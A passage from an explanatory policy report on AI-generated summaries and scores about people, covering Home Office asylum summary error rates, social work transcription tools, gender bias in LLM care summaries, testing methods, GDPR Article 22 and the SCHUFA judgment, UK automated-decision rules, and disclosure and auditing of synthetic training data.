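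Open Rights Group's October investigation included figures from the live system. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July, and that 45 (22%) failed an initial assessment. The experts examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. Illingworth reports that 139 passed the first check, which leaves 19 that neither passed nor failed.

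Open Rights Group describes both rates as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. They may be, but the pilot used a different standard for failure. In the pilot, a summary could fail for missing information. According to a Home Office disclosure that Illingworth quotes, a live summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Markers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make it fail. The live rate may therefore leave out summaries with serious omissions that would have failed in the pilot. A marker could fail a badly incomplete summary as not useful, but the criteria don't require this. The live rate may also include summaries that were accurate but unhelpful.

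Sampling error matters less here. If the experts picked the 203 summaries at random, the 15% figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Even the stricter second check therefore suggests that at least one in ten live summaries was unfit for use.

The group's figure of 0.3% for the share of summaries checked depends on an estimate, because nobody outside the department knows how many summaries the tool produced. The group multiplied an average of 17,515 cases a month by four to get about 70,000, and assumed one summary for each case. Since the tool started only at the end of April, three months of cases, or about 52,500, may be a better estimate, which would make the share 0.4%. If 15% of that many summaries were unfit for use, officials would have received nearly 8,000 unfit summaries.

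Over four months, officials sent seven reports to the inbox the Home Office set up for reporting errors. Illingworth rightly says that this number reflects how rarely people use voluntary reporting channels more than how accurate the summaries are. A sample of 203 summaries had 30 failures, which suggests that officials either don't notice most faulty summaries or don't report them. Either way, the department can't use staff complaints to estimate its error rate.

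Outsiders can't easily examine the earlier evidence either. The Home Office refused a request for more information about how it had evaluated its pilots. The regulator, the ICO, upheld the refusal in June 2026 in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), on the grounds that the information concerned the formulation of government policy and that others had supplied some of it in confidence. Open Rights Group reports that the department has no plans for an independent audit and has not published the prompt, the model's written instructions for what to put in a summary.

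These figures don't cover tools that officials use without permission. Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had used applications such as Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

### Notes of social workers' meetings

Social workers increasingly use tools that record and transcribe conversations and draft the official notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, investigated these tools between spring and autumn 2025. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* describes interviews with 39 social workers, plus senior staff. But in CELCIS's webinar transcript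 *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, says there were 39 interviews in total. Most were with social workers, and the rest were with managers and outside experts.

In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) writes that social workers told researchers about serious errors they had caught, including "gibberish" in place of names and false reports of suicidal ideation. A false report of suicidal ideation could change how a social worker judges the risk to a person or a parent's fitness to care for a child. Some interviewees spent a few minutes checking each document, while others spent hours.

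The study shows that such errors happen, but interviews can't show how often. Social workers could describe only the errors they had noticed, and they were least likely to notice omissions unless they remembered the conversation well. Unlike an asylum official reading a summary of an interview someone else conducted, social workers were in the room and can check the note against their own memory, though that memory becomes less reliable the longer they wait.

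Most interviewees were enthusiastic. Some said the tools halved the time they spent on documents, while others said they only occasionally saved two or three minutes. In the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said that staff in a pilot there had saved up to nine hours a week and that their records had become more detailed and accurate. His staff must edit every note before it enters the file. Managers also check that notes are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. This is a sensible check on style, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting can't tell from a well-written note whether it is true.

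Parker accepts that these tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. This is a fair point, and it applies to asylum summaries too. People also mishear, forget and leave things out, so a tool's error rate is much more useful when compared with the error rate of the notes it replaces. Councils rarely collect either rate. The Institute found that councils judged the tools mainly on efficiency and paid less attention to how they affected people receiving care.

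The same kind of technology is now widespread in medicine. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Christian policy charity, cites the Institute's finding that 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through one software platform. Some of those GPs may not use it, but at that scale even a low error rate would affect many patients.

### The same notes for a man and a woman

Parker suggests that a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain error. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, looked for exactly that, using the records of 617 older people from a London council. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), took social workers' descriptions of each person's needs and made a second version with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old,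 white British woman" became "Mr Smith" and "man". Everything else stayed the same. Four language models then summarised both versions at six different maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. (LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, calls these pairs, but there were half as many pairs, 14,808.)

The test rests on an idea called *counterfactual fairness*, which requires a system to treat a person as it would have treated her had she belonged to another group and been otherwise identical. In symbols,

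P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x), for every y.

Here A is the person's gender, X is everything else in her notes, and Ŷ(a) is the system's output when the notes give her gender as a. The equation holds if changing a to a′ leaves the probability of every possible output the same. This is easy to check when the output is an insurance premium, but summaries vary in so many small ways that Rickman instead compared how often particular words appeared and how positive the text sounded.

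Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health in the male versions (15,065 against 14,391) and 8% more about mental health (3,623 against 3,351). It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history", and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair of summaries, a man went into hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with identical notes had "subsequent health complications".

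Most of these differences came from omissions. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, about one per 1,600 summaries, in which a model had named a condition missing from the original notes. Eleven were in female versions and seven in male ones. The search would not have caught an invented event or remark. Someone who tested these summaries only for false diagnoses would have given Gemma an excellent score and missed the main problem.

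The result comes from texts of at most 500 words, far shorter than an asylum transcript or a full care file, all from a single council. The two newer models date from 2024 and were small even then, and LSE notes that it is unclear which models councils use. Rickman did not measure whether anyone got less care because of a summary. But a council that allocates care by need would have reason to worry if its summaries consistently mentioned fewer of women's health problems. Rickman thinks a face-to-face assessment would correct some of the resulting misjudgements, but probably not all.

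### How to test a tool that writes about people

A good test compares each generated record with its source material. Before looking at the summary, the marker should read the transcript or listen to the recording and list the facts that bear on the decision. Someone who starts with the summary tends to check its contents and miss facts it omits. A second marker should do the same independently, because people disagree about which facts matter, and the rate of disagreement shows how far to trust the scores.

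Inventions and omissions need separate rates, because they have different denominators:

invention rate = unsupported statements in the summary ÷ all statements in the summary

omission rate = important facts missing from the summary ÷ all important facts in the source.

If a summary makes 20 statements, one of them unsupported, and leaves out three of the 12 important facts in the transcript, its invention rate is 5% and its omission rate is 25%. The developer could truthfully advertise that 95% of the tool's statements were accurate without mentioning the omissions. Markers can count wrong attributions as unsupported statements, but should also record them separately because a keyword search is likely to miss them.

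The tester also needs to know what share of whole records contains a serious error, since an official decides on one person at a time. Low rates for single facts add up quickly. If a tool has a 2% chance of omitting each of 12 important facts, and the omissions are independent, the chance that a summary lacks at least one is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22.

More than a fifth of summaries would then be missing something important.

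Markers should also weigh errors by their effect on the decision. The Home Office already has a suitable scale in Calibre, which Tuckett reproduces. A minor error would not affect the outcome, a significant error indicates serious weaknesses or omissions, and a critical error means the outcome may be unreliable. Markers could apply it to summaries. A wrong departure month might be minor in one claim but critical in another where the official doubts the claimant because her dates don't match. Any critical error should fail the summary, whether the tool invented a fact or left one out. On the Home Office's present form, a summary that omits the central threat could pass if the marker still found it useful and consistent.

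The sample should be a random selection of live cases, with enough long interviews, interpreted interviews and less common kinds of claim to examine each group separately. A department would need roughly 750 records to measure a critical error rate of about 2% to within 1 percentage point. Checking them would take a lot of careful reading, but they are a small fraction of the cases the Home Office handles in a month.

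The tester looks for differences between groups by changing a person's gender or nationality in the source and comparing the two summaries. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in AI systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, shows how to make such changes carefully. It keeps the patient's symptoms, vital signs, history and medicines the same. The main test changes both gender and first name. Other versions change only the gender, or swap the name for another of the same gender and race, which helps show what the model is responding to.

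The audit also measures how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed, which gives testers a baseline. Language models can give different outputs on repeated runs, even at the setting meant to prevent this. If two summaries of the same transcript disagree about 6% of the important facts, a 7% disagreement between the male and female versions is weak evidence of bias. Measuring tools can also be unreliable. In Rickman's study, one of the three programs considered for scoring the text's tone gave different scores to identical notes about men and women, so Rickman dropped it.

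Swapping a person's gender doesn't work for every case. *EQUITRIAGE* leaves conditions such as pregnancy out of its pairs, and Rickman removed notes that mentioned domestic violence, because changing the pronoun would not have produced a comparable situation. In asylum cases, violence against women may be the whole basis of a claim. Nationality is harder to swap, since a different country means different place names, parties and dangers. Testers can swap it in passages that would make sense anywhere, such as an account of an injury or a journey. For other passages, they have to compare omission rates between real groups of claimants, using the transcript as the standard, and allow for differences in the length and complexity of the interviews.

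The developer or deployer should repeat the whole test whenever the model or its prompt changes. Llama 3 and Gemma came out in the same year and summarised the same notes, but differed completely on gender bias, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its replacement. A fixed set of old cases makes it easy to compare results before and after a change, and a fresh random sample helps detect whether the tool has improved only on cases its developers know. Both sets should include summaries that experienced staff wrote without the tool, mixed in so that the markers don't know which is which.

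## When does the law treat a generated score or summary as an automated decision?

Under EU and UK data protection law, a generated score can count as an automated decision if it effectively settles the outcome and no person seriously considers the case. A summary that an official reads before deciding will rarely count, even if it is wrong. The rights that come with automated decisions therefore protect only some people from faulty generated data, and the rest have to rely on more general duties of accuracy and fairness.

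### Article 22 of the GDPR

France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea from there through a 1995 EU directive to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The processing is often *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health or reliability as a borrower.

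Article 22 is worded as a right, but it works as a ban, so the person does not have to object first. An organisation may make a decision the article covers only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, such as a way to request human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

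Having someone approve every result is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. In guidelines adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities asked for meaningful human involvement, "not a token review", as Rijo notes.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for unlawful automated decision-making. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first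 (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

Uber ran the system and also cut off the drivers, so the decision was clearly Uber's. The decision-maker is less obvious when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders information about people's creditworthiness, including a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she believed was wrong.

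SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but refused to say which facts it had used or how much weight it gave each, citing trade secrecy. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a credit agency makes an automated decision simply by calculating a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

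In December 2023 the court answered yes. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, takes the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

- **A decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. Its preamble mentions "a measure" that affects someone, and the court read the term broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- **Solely automated.** SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated.
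- **A serious effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases.

The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that comes with automated decisions. The bank might owe her one, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court therefore held that a score of this kind is itself an automated decision, which the agency may make only under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

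The judgment puts duties on the agency, which would know if its model had been trained partly on synthetic applicants, when the bank probably would not. The court added that any national law authorising such scoring must require suitable statistical methods, steps to minimise errors, and protection against discriminatory effects. An agency that had never tested its model on real members of the target population would struggle to show that it met these requirements.

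However, a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out that the ruling treated the score as a decision because of a finding that banks nearly always followed a low one. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank buys it and only evidence when another does, and the agency may not know how each buyer uses it.

The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly", and refusal rates alone can mislead. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. If most of them also have too little income for the loan, the bank might have refused them anyway. A better measure is how often the bank would have decided differently if the score had been higher. The bank could estimate this by having staff assess a sample of applications without seeing the scores.

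In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in another case, C-203/22, that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. The ruling gave people like OQ a stronger claim to an explanation, but it did not settle how the threshold applies to written text.

### Could a summary be a decision?

A plain summary is probably not a decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, where an "insufficient" credit score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender can check for that pattern by sorting applications by score and seeing what happened to those below the cut-off. A summary of an asylum interview has no scale on which it could be "insufficient". It reports what the claimant told her interviewer, without recommending refusal or ranking her against anyone else.

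Generated text that contains a verdict is closer to an automated decision. Suppose a recruitment firm interviews candidates by chatbot and sends employers a paragraph about each, some of which end with "limited evidence of leadership". If employers reject nearly everyone whose paragraph ends that way, the phrase works like a low score. The firm, unlike the employers, also knows how its system arrived at the phrase. A court could apply the SCHUFA judgment here without extending it much.

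The judgment is less useful when one organisation both writes the summary and makes the decision, as the Home Office does, because the gap that worried the CJEU was between two companies. The relevant question is then whether the official played a real part in the decision.

An experiment could help show whether a summary determines officials' decisions. Suppose 100 officials receive the same transcript, which describes two threats against the claimant. Fifty also receive a summary that mentions both threats, and the other 50 receive one that omits the second threat. If 20 officials in the first group refuse the claim and 45 in the second do, the omission has raised the refusal rate from 40% to 90%. That would be alarming, but many of the officials would still have reached their own view, and a lawyer for the department could argue that the summary did not determine the outcome. A generated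 record can therefore do a lot of damage while falling well short of the "almost all cases" threshold.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would have replaced the right with a list of circumstances in which organisations may rely on automation alone. It would also have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. These changes would have made more automated decisions lawful but largely kept the test for what counts as one.

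The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, appear to have dropped the proposal. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed its removal from an early compromise text. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes changes on AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but none to Article 22, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the proposal has not been restored.

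The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments to the package's rules on data protection and online privacy. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament should reach a common position in February, after which talks with the Council can begin. Until the talks produce a new law, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply as they stand.

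### The UK rules

The UK moved away from the EU's approach on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Article 22A defines an automated decision, 22B restricts the use of sensitive data, 22C sets out the safeguards, and 22D lets ministers add detail through regulations, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A–22D |
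|---|---|---|
| Starting point | ADM is banned unless an exception applies | ADM is allowed with safeguards unless a restriction applies |
| Ordinary personal data | Needs a contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent | Any lawful basis will do, except "recognised legitimate interest" (a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes) |
| Sensitive data | Needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law | Needs explicit consent, or a contract or legal authorisation together with a substantial public interest condition |
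| Human involvement | The article says "solely" but does not define it | The article refers to "no meaningful human involvement" |

The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so UK courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also defines "decision" broadly, as a conclusion or outcome, reached after some analysis, that may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. For example, a lettings platform makes a decision when its system uses someone's rental history and payment behaviour to block a lease. Rejecting a type of card that a shop owner has chosen not to accept doesn't count, because the till only applies the owner's rule.

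That exception does not cover a rule like "Reject everyone who scores below 60." A person also set this rule in advance, but the score it relies on is an evaluation of each applicant.

The draft lists five things that a person should do or have for her involvement to be meaningful. She should:

- review the decision at a point when doing so can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
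- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list isn't exhaustive, and the ICO wants reviewers to apply it to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If a benefits office automatically refuses 2,000 claims and a manager carefully reviews 100 of them before the refusals are issued, the other 1,900 are still automated decisions. Checking a sample is, however, a good way to estimate how often a system goes wrong.

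The person must also step in before the organisation applies the decision and while she can still change it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. The bank's decisions are automated, however thorough the later reviews are. They are still automated even if people designed the system or typed in the data. Organisations should also record how the person was involved and consider how heavily the decision relies on profiling, which reviewers can find hard to explain or challenge.

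Article 22A is law, but these criteria are still a draft. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, still lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. Regulations that took effect on 12 May also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year (*Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026).

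### Red, amber and green candidates

The ICO compared its test with employers' practice by speaking with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through, but the evidence suggested that the tools did more than that.

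The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks each job candidate red, amber or green and shows the manager everyone's answers. She is trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them and could have read every answer.

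One recruitment process can therefore be automated for some applicants and not for others. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the tool marks 100 green, 300 amber and 600 red. At five minutes each, reading every application would take about 83 hours, while reading only the green ones would take a little over eight. The tool saves time mainly because the manager skips the red candidates, and skipping them also makes their rejections automated decisions.

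The manager's review can catch errors that would harm the employer, but not those that would harm an applicant. If the tool wrongly marks a weak candidate green, she will probably notice when she reads the answers. But nobody reads the answers of candidates marked red. If the tool misreads a strong candidate's answers and marks that candidate red, the employer won't discover the mistake, just as a lender doesn't find out that someone it refused would have repaid the loan.

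Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is across the economy, and the ICO does not say how many of them worked this way. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc, which ran the survey, sells background checks to employers, so the figure is best read as a rough indication. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

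The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. It also expects developers to review how they design and market their tools. In the EU, data protection authorities plan to examine automated recruitment together in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

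### A careful decision based on a faulty record

None of the ICO's five criteria requires the data to be accurate. Its draft gives the example of an employer whose clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. An HR manager reviews the system's data and issues a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful human involvement. If the clock ran ten minutes fast, the manager could review the data carefully, with full authority to take no action, and still warn someone who was never late. The warning would still be a human decision, so the ADM safeguards would not apply.

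The same can happen with an asylum summary. Suppose a trained official with authority to grant a claim reads a summary that omits the second threat against the claimant, considers the claim carefully and refuses it. Because a person made the decision, the claimant doesn't get the safeguards that Article 22C would have given her if a machine had made it, which include being told about the decision and being able to contest it. The omission may have done just as much harm in either case. She may have other rights, such as an appeal, but they don't depend on whether AI was involved.

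The fifth criterion might narrow this gap. If "relevant data" includes the transcript, an official who read only the summary has not met the criterion. The ICO's example of a properly run recruitment process supports this reading, because the recruiter reviews the candidates' own answers and has access to their CVs as well as the tool's ranking. But the criterion refers to the data on which the decision was based, and an official could truthfully say that she based hers on the summary. The final guidance could settle this by requiring reviewers to check the source material for any fact that decides the case.

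The current law can reasonably be defended. Officials relied on bad interpreters and careless notes long before AI, and nobody thought this made their decisions automated. Article 22 and its UK successors cover decisions made without a person, while other rules cover bad evidence. This division works only if those other rules are strong enough.

### Accuracy and fairness

The general principles of the GDPR and the UK GDPR apply to all use of personal data, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Organisations must process data fairly and transparently, keep it accurate, and be able to demonstrate that they do. If a summary includes a police beating that the claimant never mentioned, it is inaccurate even if a careful official makes the final decision.

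The accuracy principle is less helpful with omissions, because every sentence in a summary can be true while the second threat is missing. A claimant could argue that such a summary is misleading about her case, and therefore inaccurate for its purpose, but this is harder than pointing to a false statement. Fairness may be the better argument where omissions follow a pattern. Rickman found that Gemma left out more of women's health problems than men's. A council that knew its tool did this would struggle to call its use of the tool fair.

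The principle hardly covers flaws caused by synthetic training data, because data about an invented applicant is nobody's personal data. If a lender's invented records make its model score self-employed drivers too low, every detail in each driver's file may still be correct, and the only fault is the weight the model gives those details. Equality law covers discrimination on grounds such as sex or race, but not on the ground of being a self-employed driver, so a driver would have to argue that the scoring was unfair or that it discriminated on one of the covered grounds.

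### Public law and the asylum tools

Public bodies have further duties, and the legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools relies heavily on them. Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote the opinion, which Open Rights Group published in March 2026. It covers the summarisation tool and a second tool that caseworkers use to search information about claimants' home countries. The barristers concluded that aspects of the Home Office's use of these tools are likely to be unlawful.

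According to EIN, one argument concerns what the Home Office should have found out before using the tools. Under the *Tameside* duty, a public body must take reasonable steps to gather the information it needs for a decision. The barristers think this information includes how accurate the tools are, whether they affect the quality of decisions, whether they are biased, and whether something other than AI could save as much time. The Home Office can reply that it ran a pilot and checks some live summaries. Courts usually give public bodies considerable latitude over how much to investigate, so the outcome would depend on whether those checks were reasonable for decisions this serious.

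Other arguments concern the individual decision. An official must consider all the relevant evidence, and according to the opinion, there is "a significant risk" that someone who relies on the summary will miss part of it. A court can also set aside a decision that rests on a material error of fact. This could help the claimant whose summary contains an invented beating, because she could use the transcript to show the error. It would help most if the refusal letter repeated the mistake. If the summary left something out, the letter might not mention it either, and she would have to work out why.

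The government's main answer, which Norris gave Parliament in April, is that officials must read all the evidence before deciding. If they do, the department has a good reply to the claim that they overlook evidence, and a strong case that their decisions are not automated. Both arguments weaken if some officials read only the summary. The rule alone can't establish that officials read everything, because the ICO found that hiring managers had similar instructions and didn't follow them.

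The answer also doesn't address the barristers' argument about fairness. They argue that claimants have a common law right to know that the department is using AI and how, and to see the summaries, because claimants are well placed to correct mistakes about their own accounts. Having an official read every page doesn't give claimants that chance. The barristers also warn in their opinion that, without a published equality impact assessment, the department cannot show it has met its duty to consider how the tools affect different groups.

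Lawyers commissioned by a campaign group that opposes the tools wrote the opinion, which does not bind a court. If the tools do lead to automated decisions, the department would also need to satisfy the UK's stricter conditions for using sensitive data, because the summaries contain such data about claimants' religion, politics and sexual orientation.

Public law does little for someone turned down by a private lender or employer. She can rely on data protection principles and equality law, and perhaps on the regulator's rules if the industry is regulated. Whether the decision-maker is public or private, a person is unlikely to use any of these protections if she doesn't know that her file contains a generated record.

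## Who should be told that data was generated by AI, and does telling them help?

Everyone who relies on AI-generated data, and everyone it describes, has a reason to know where it came from, but they need different facts. A developer training a credit model needs to know what method produced the fictional applicants in its dataset. The lender that buys the model needs to know how it performs on real people. An official reading an AI-generated summary needs the source passage for each statement, and the person described needs to see the summary while she can still correct it. A label that says only "generated by AI" provides none of this information, though it may prompt someone to ask for it.

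### From the dataset's maker to the developer

The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, warns in *Ethical considerations relating to the creation and use of synthetic data* (2025) that people could mistake realistic synthetic data for real data if it isn't labelled. It asks anyone who creates or shares a synthetic dataset to state at least its intended use, its limitations, how it was made, how closely it resembles the original data, and whether it is fully synthetic, partially synthetic or a hybrid. It also says that researchers who publish results based on synthetic data should explain why they didn't use the original data and what problems they had.

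The guidance is meant for research and statistics, and a developer of a scoring system needs more information than it calls for. Suppose the lender with too few delivery drivers in its data had bought synthetic records of self-employed borrowers from a company that generated them from the records of accountants and dentists. The company could truthfully say that the data was fully synthetic and very close to the original. The lender would realise that the data was a poor guide to drivers only if the company also described the people whose records it had used.

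The table sets out what a useful note would contain and compares the Authority's minimum with AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, gives the text in *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024).

| Contents of the note | What the developer can do with it | UK Statistics Authority | AB 2013 |
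|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | See who is missing | Not listed separately | Sources or owners |
| Generation method | Look for that method's known weaknesses | Yes | No |
| Assumptions | Compare them with the target population | Not listed separately | No |
| Intended use | Avoid using the data for something else | Yes | How the datasets serve the system's purpose |
| Known failures | Test those cases first | Yes, as "limitations" | No |
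| Synthetic share | Judge how much real data to add | Only whether fully synthetic, partially synthetic or hybrid | Only whether the developer used synthetic data |

Even if dataset makers can't state the assumptions built into a large language model, they can name the model, keep the instructions they gave it, and report how a system trained on the generated records performed on real cases.

### From the developer to the deployer

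A lender that buys a finished model needs the dataset note and the test results for each group, including how many real people the test covered. If the lender learns that 60% of the training records were synthetic and that the test covered only 40 real self-employed people, it can ask for a larger test or run its own. It can also have staff decide applications from self-employed people until the new results are in.

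AB 2013 won't give the lender this information. It covers generative AI, which it defines as AI that can produce content such as text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. A model that returns only a credit score almost certainly falls outside that definition. The system must also be for use by members of the public. The law excludes a hospital's medical staff from that group, so a note-taking tool that only they use is probably not covered either. A general chatbot that anyone in California can use is covered if its developer released or substantially modified it on or after 1 January 2022.

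Even a developer covered by the law has to disclose little about synthetic data. It must state whether it used synthetic data generation and may explain why, but it doesn't have to say how much of the data is synthetic or how it made that data. The definition covers only artificial data that is made from "seed data" and shares some of its statistical characteristics. This seems to exclude data simulated purely from background knowledge, where the maker's assumptions matter most. A 2025 maintenance bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), left these requirements unchanged.

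The law's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted the disclosures to help people decide whether to trust a system, compare it with others and make up for its shortcomings, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A bare "yes" on synthetic data hardly helps with any of these, because a developer would give the same answer whether 2% or 90% of its training data was synthetic. The answer is useful mainly because it gives a buyer a reason to ask for more detail.

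Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026), so California can still enforce the law.

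### Detecting synthetic data that nobody disclosed

A developer may hide its use of synthetic data, or may not know that a supplier used it. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents three ways for an outsider to detect the use of synthetic data from the finished product, without seeing the training data.

*Metric-based auditing* needs only the ability to send the model inputs and read its answers. It relies on the fact that text written by language models has distinctive features. A model trained on such text learns those features, and tends to be more confident when it meets them again. To audit a spam filter, for example, the auditor:

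1. collects real emails and has a language model write others
2. trains 20 small filters of her own, ten on real emails only and ten with synthetic ones included
3. gives each filter 200 synthetic emails and finds the average confidence that best separates the two kinds of filter
4. gives the same emails to the filter under audit.

She concludes that the filter was trained partly on synthetic data if

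(1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ)[yᵢ] > τ.

Here n is the number of emails, C(xᵢ)[yᵢ] is the probability that the filter gives to the correct label for email i, and τ (tau) is the threshold from the third step. Across three text-sorting tasks, this method correctly determined whether a model had been trained with synthetic data for 86.8% of models on average. Half the models had been, so guessing would have scored 50%. Training the 20 comparison filters cost less than $2 in computing.

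The researchers adapted the method for models that write summaries. The auditor gives the model real texts and compares its summaries with ones that people wrote. A model trained on synthetic summaries should match the human-written ones less closely, and this test was right 88.0% of the time.

*Tuning-based auditing* requires access to the model's internal workings. The auditor trains 100 comparison models and runs a computer search for five artificial inputs, made of numbers rather than words, that best expose the difference between the two kinds. The auditor then trains a small additional model to interpret the responses. This method averaged 94.4%. It reached 98.9% when a single language model had written all the training data, but fell to 89.2% when the data mixed real text with output from several language models.

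*Classification-based auditing* extends the approach to statistical plots. Wu and colleagues could tell with 96.6% accuracy whether a plot had been made from synthetic data.

A positive result would be less reliable in practice than in these tests, which used equal numbers of models trained with and without synthetic data. Suppose a regulator audits 1,000 models, of which 100 secretly used synthetic data, and the audit is right 87% of the time for both kinds. It would catch 87 of the 100 but also flag 117 of the other 900, so more than half of the 204 flagged models would be false positives. A positive result could justify a request for documents, but not a penalty.

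The experiments also covered only small language-processing models, and the synthetic text came from language models released in 2023. The results may not hold for a credit model, because a table of incomes and repayment histories has no writing style to recognise. The audit detects only whether a developer used synthetic data, not how much or whether the model works well.

### From the deployer to the decision-maker

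A label saying that AI generated a one-page summary doesn't help an official choose which of its 20 statements to check, because the label applies equally to all of them. A link from each statement to its source passage is much more useful, because an invented statement will lead to a passage that doesn't support it, or to nothing.

Links don't reveal omissions, so the official also needs to know how often the tool leaves out important facts and in what kinds of cases. If tests show that it often misses later events in long interviews, she can read the end of the transcript herself. A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help her decide what to check.

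People often edit an AI-generated record before filing it, and then nobody can tell which words came from the AI. Keeping the first draft lets a supervisor or lawyer compare it with the final version and see what the author changed. They still need the source material to establish what happened.

### Police reports in California and Utah

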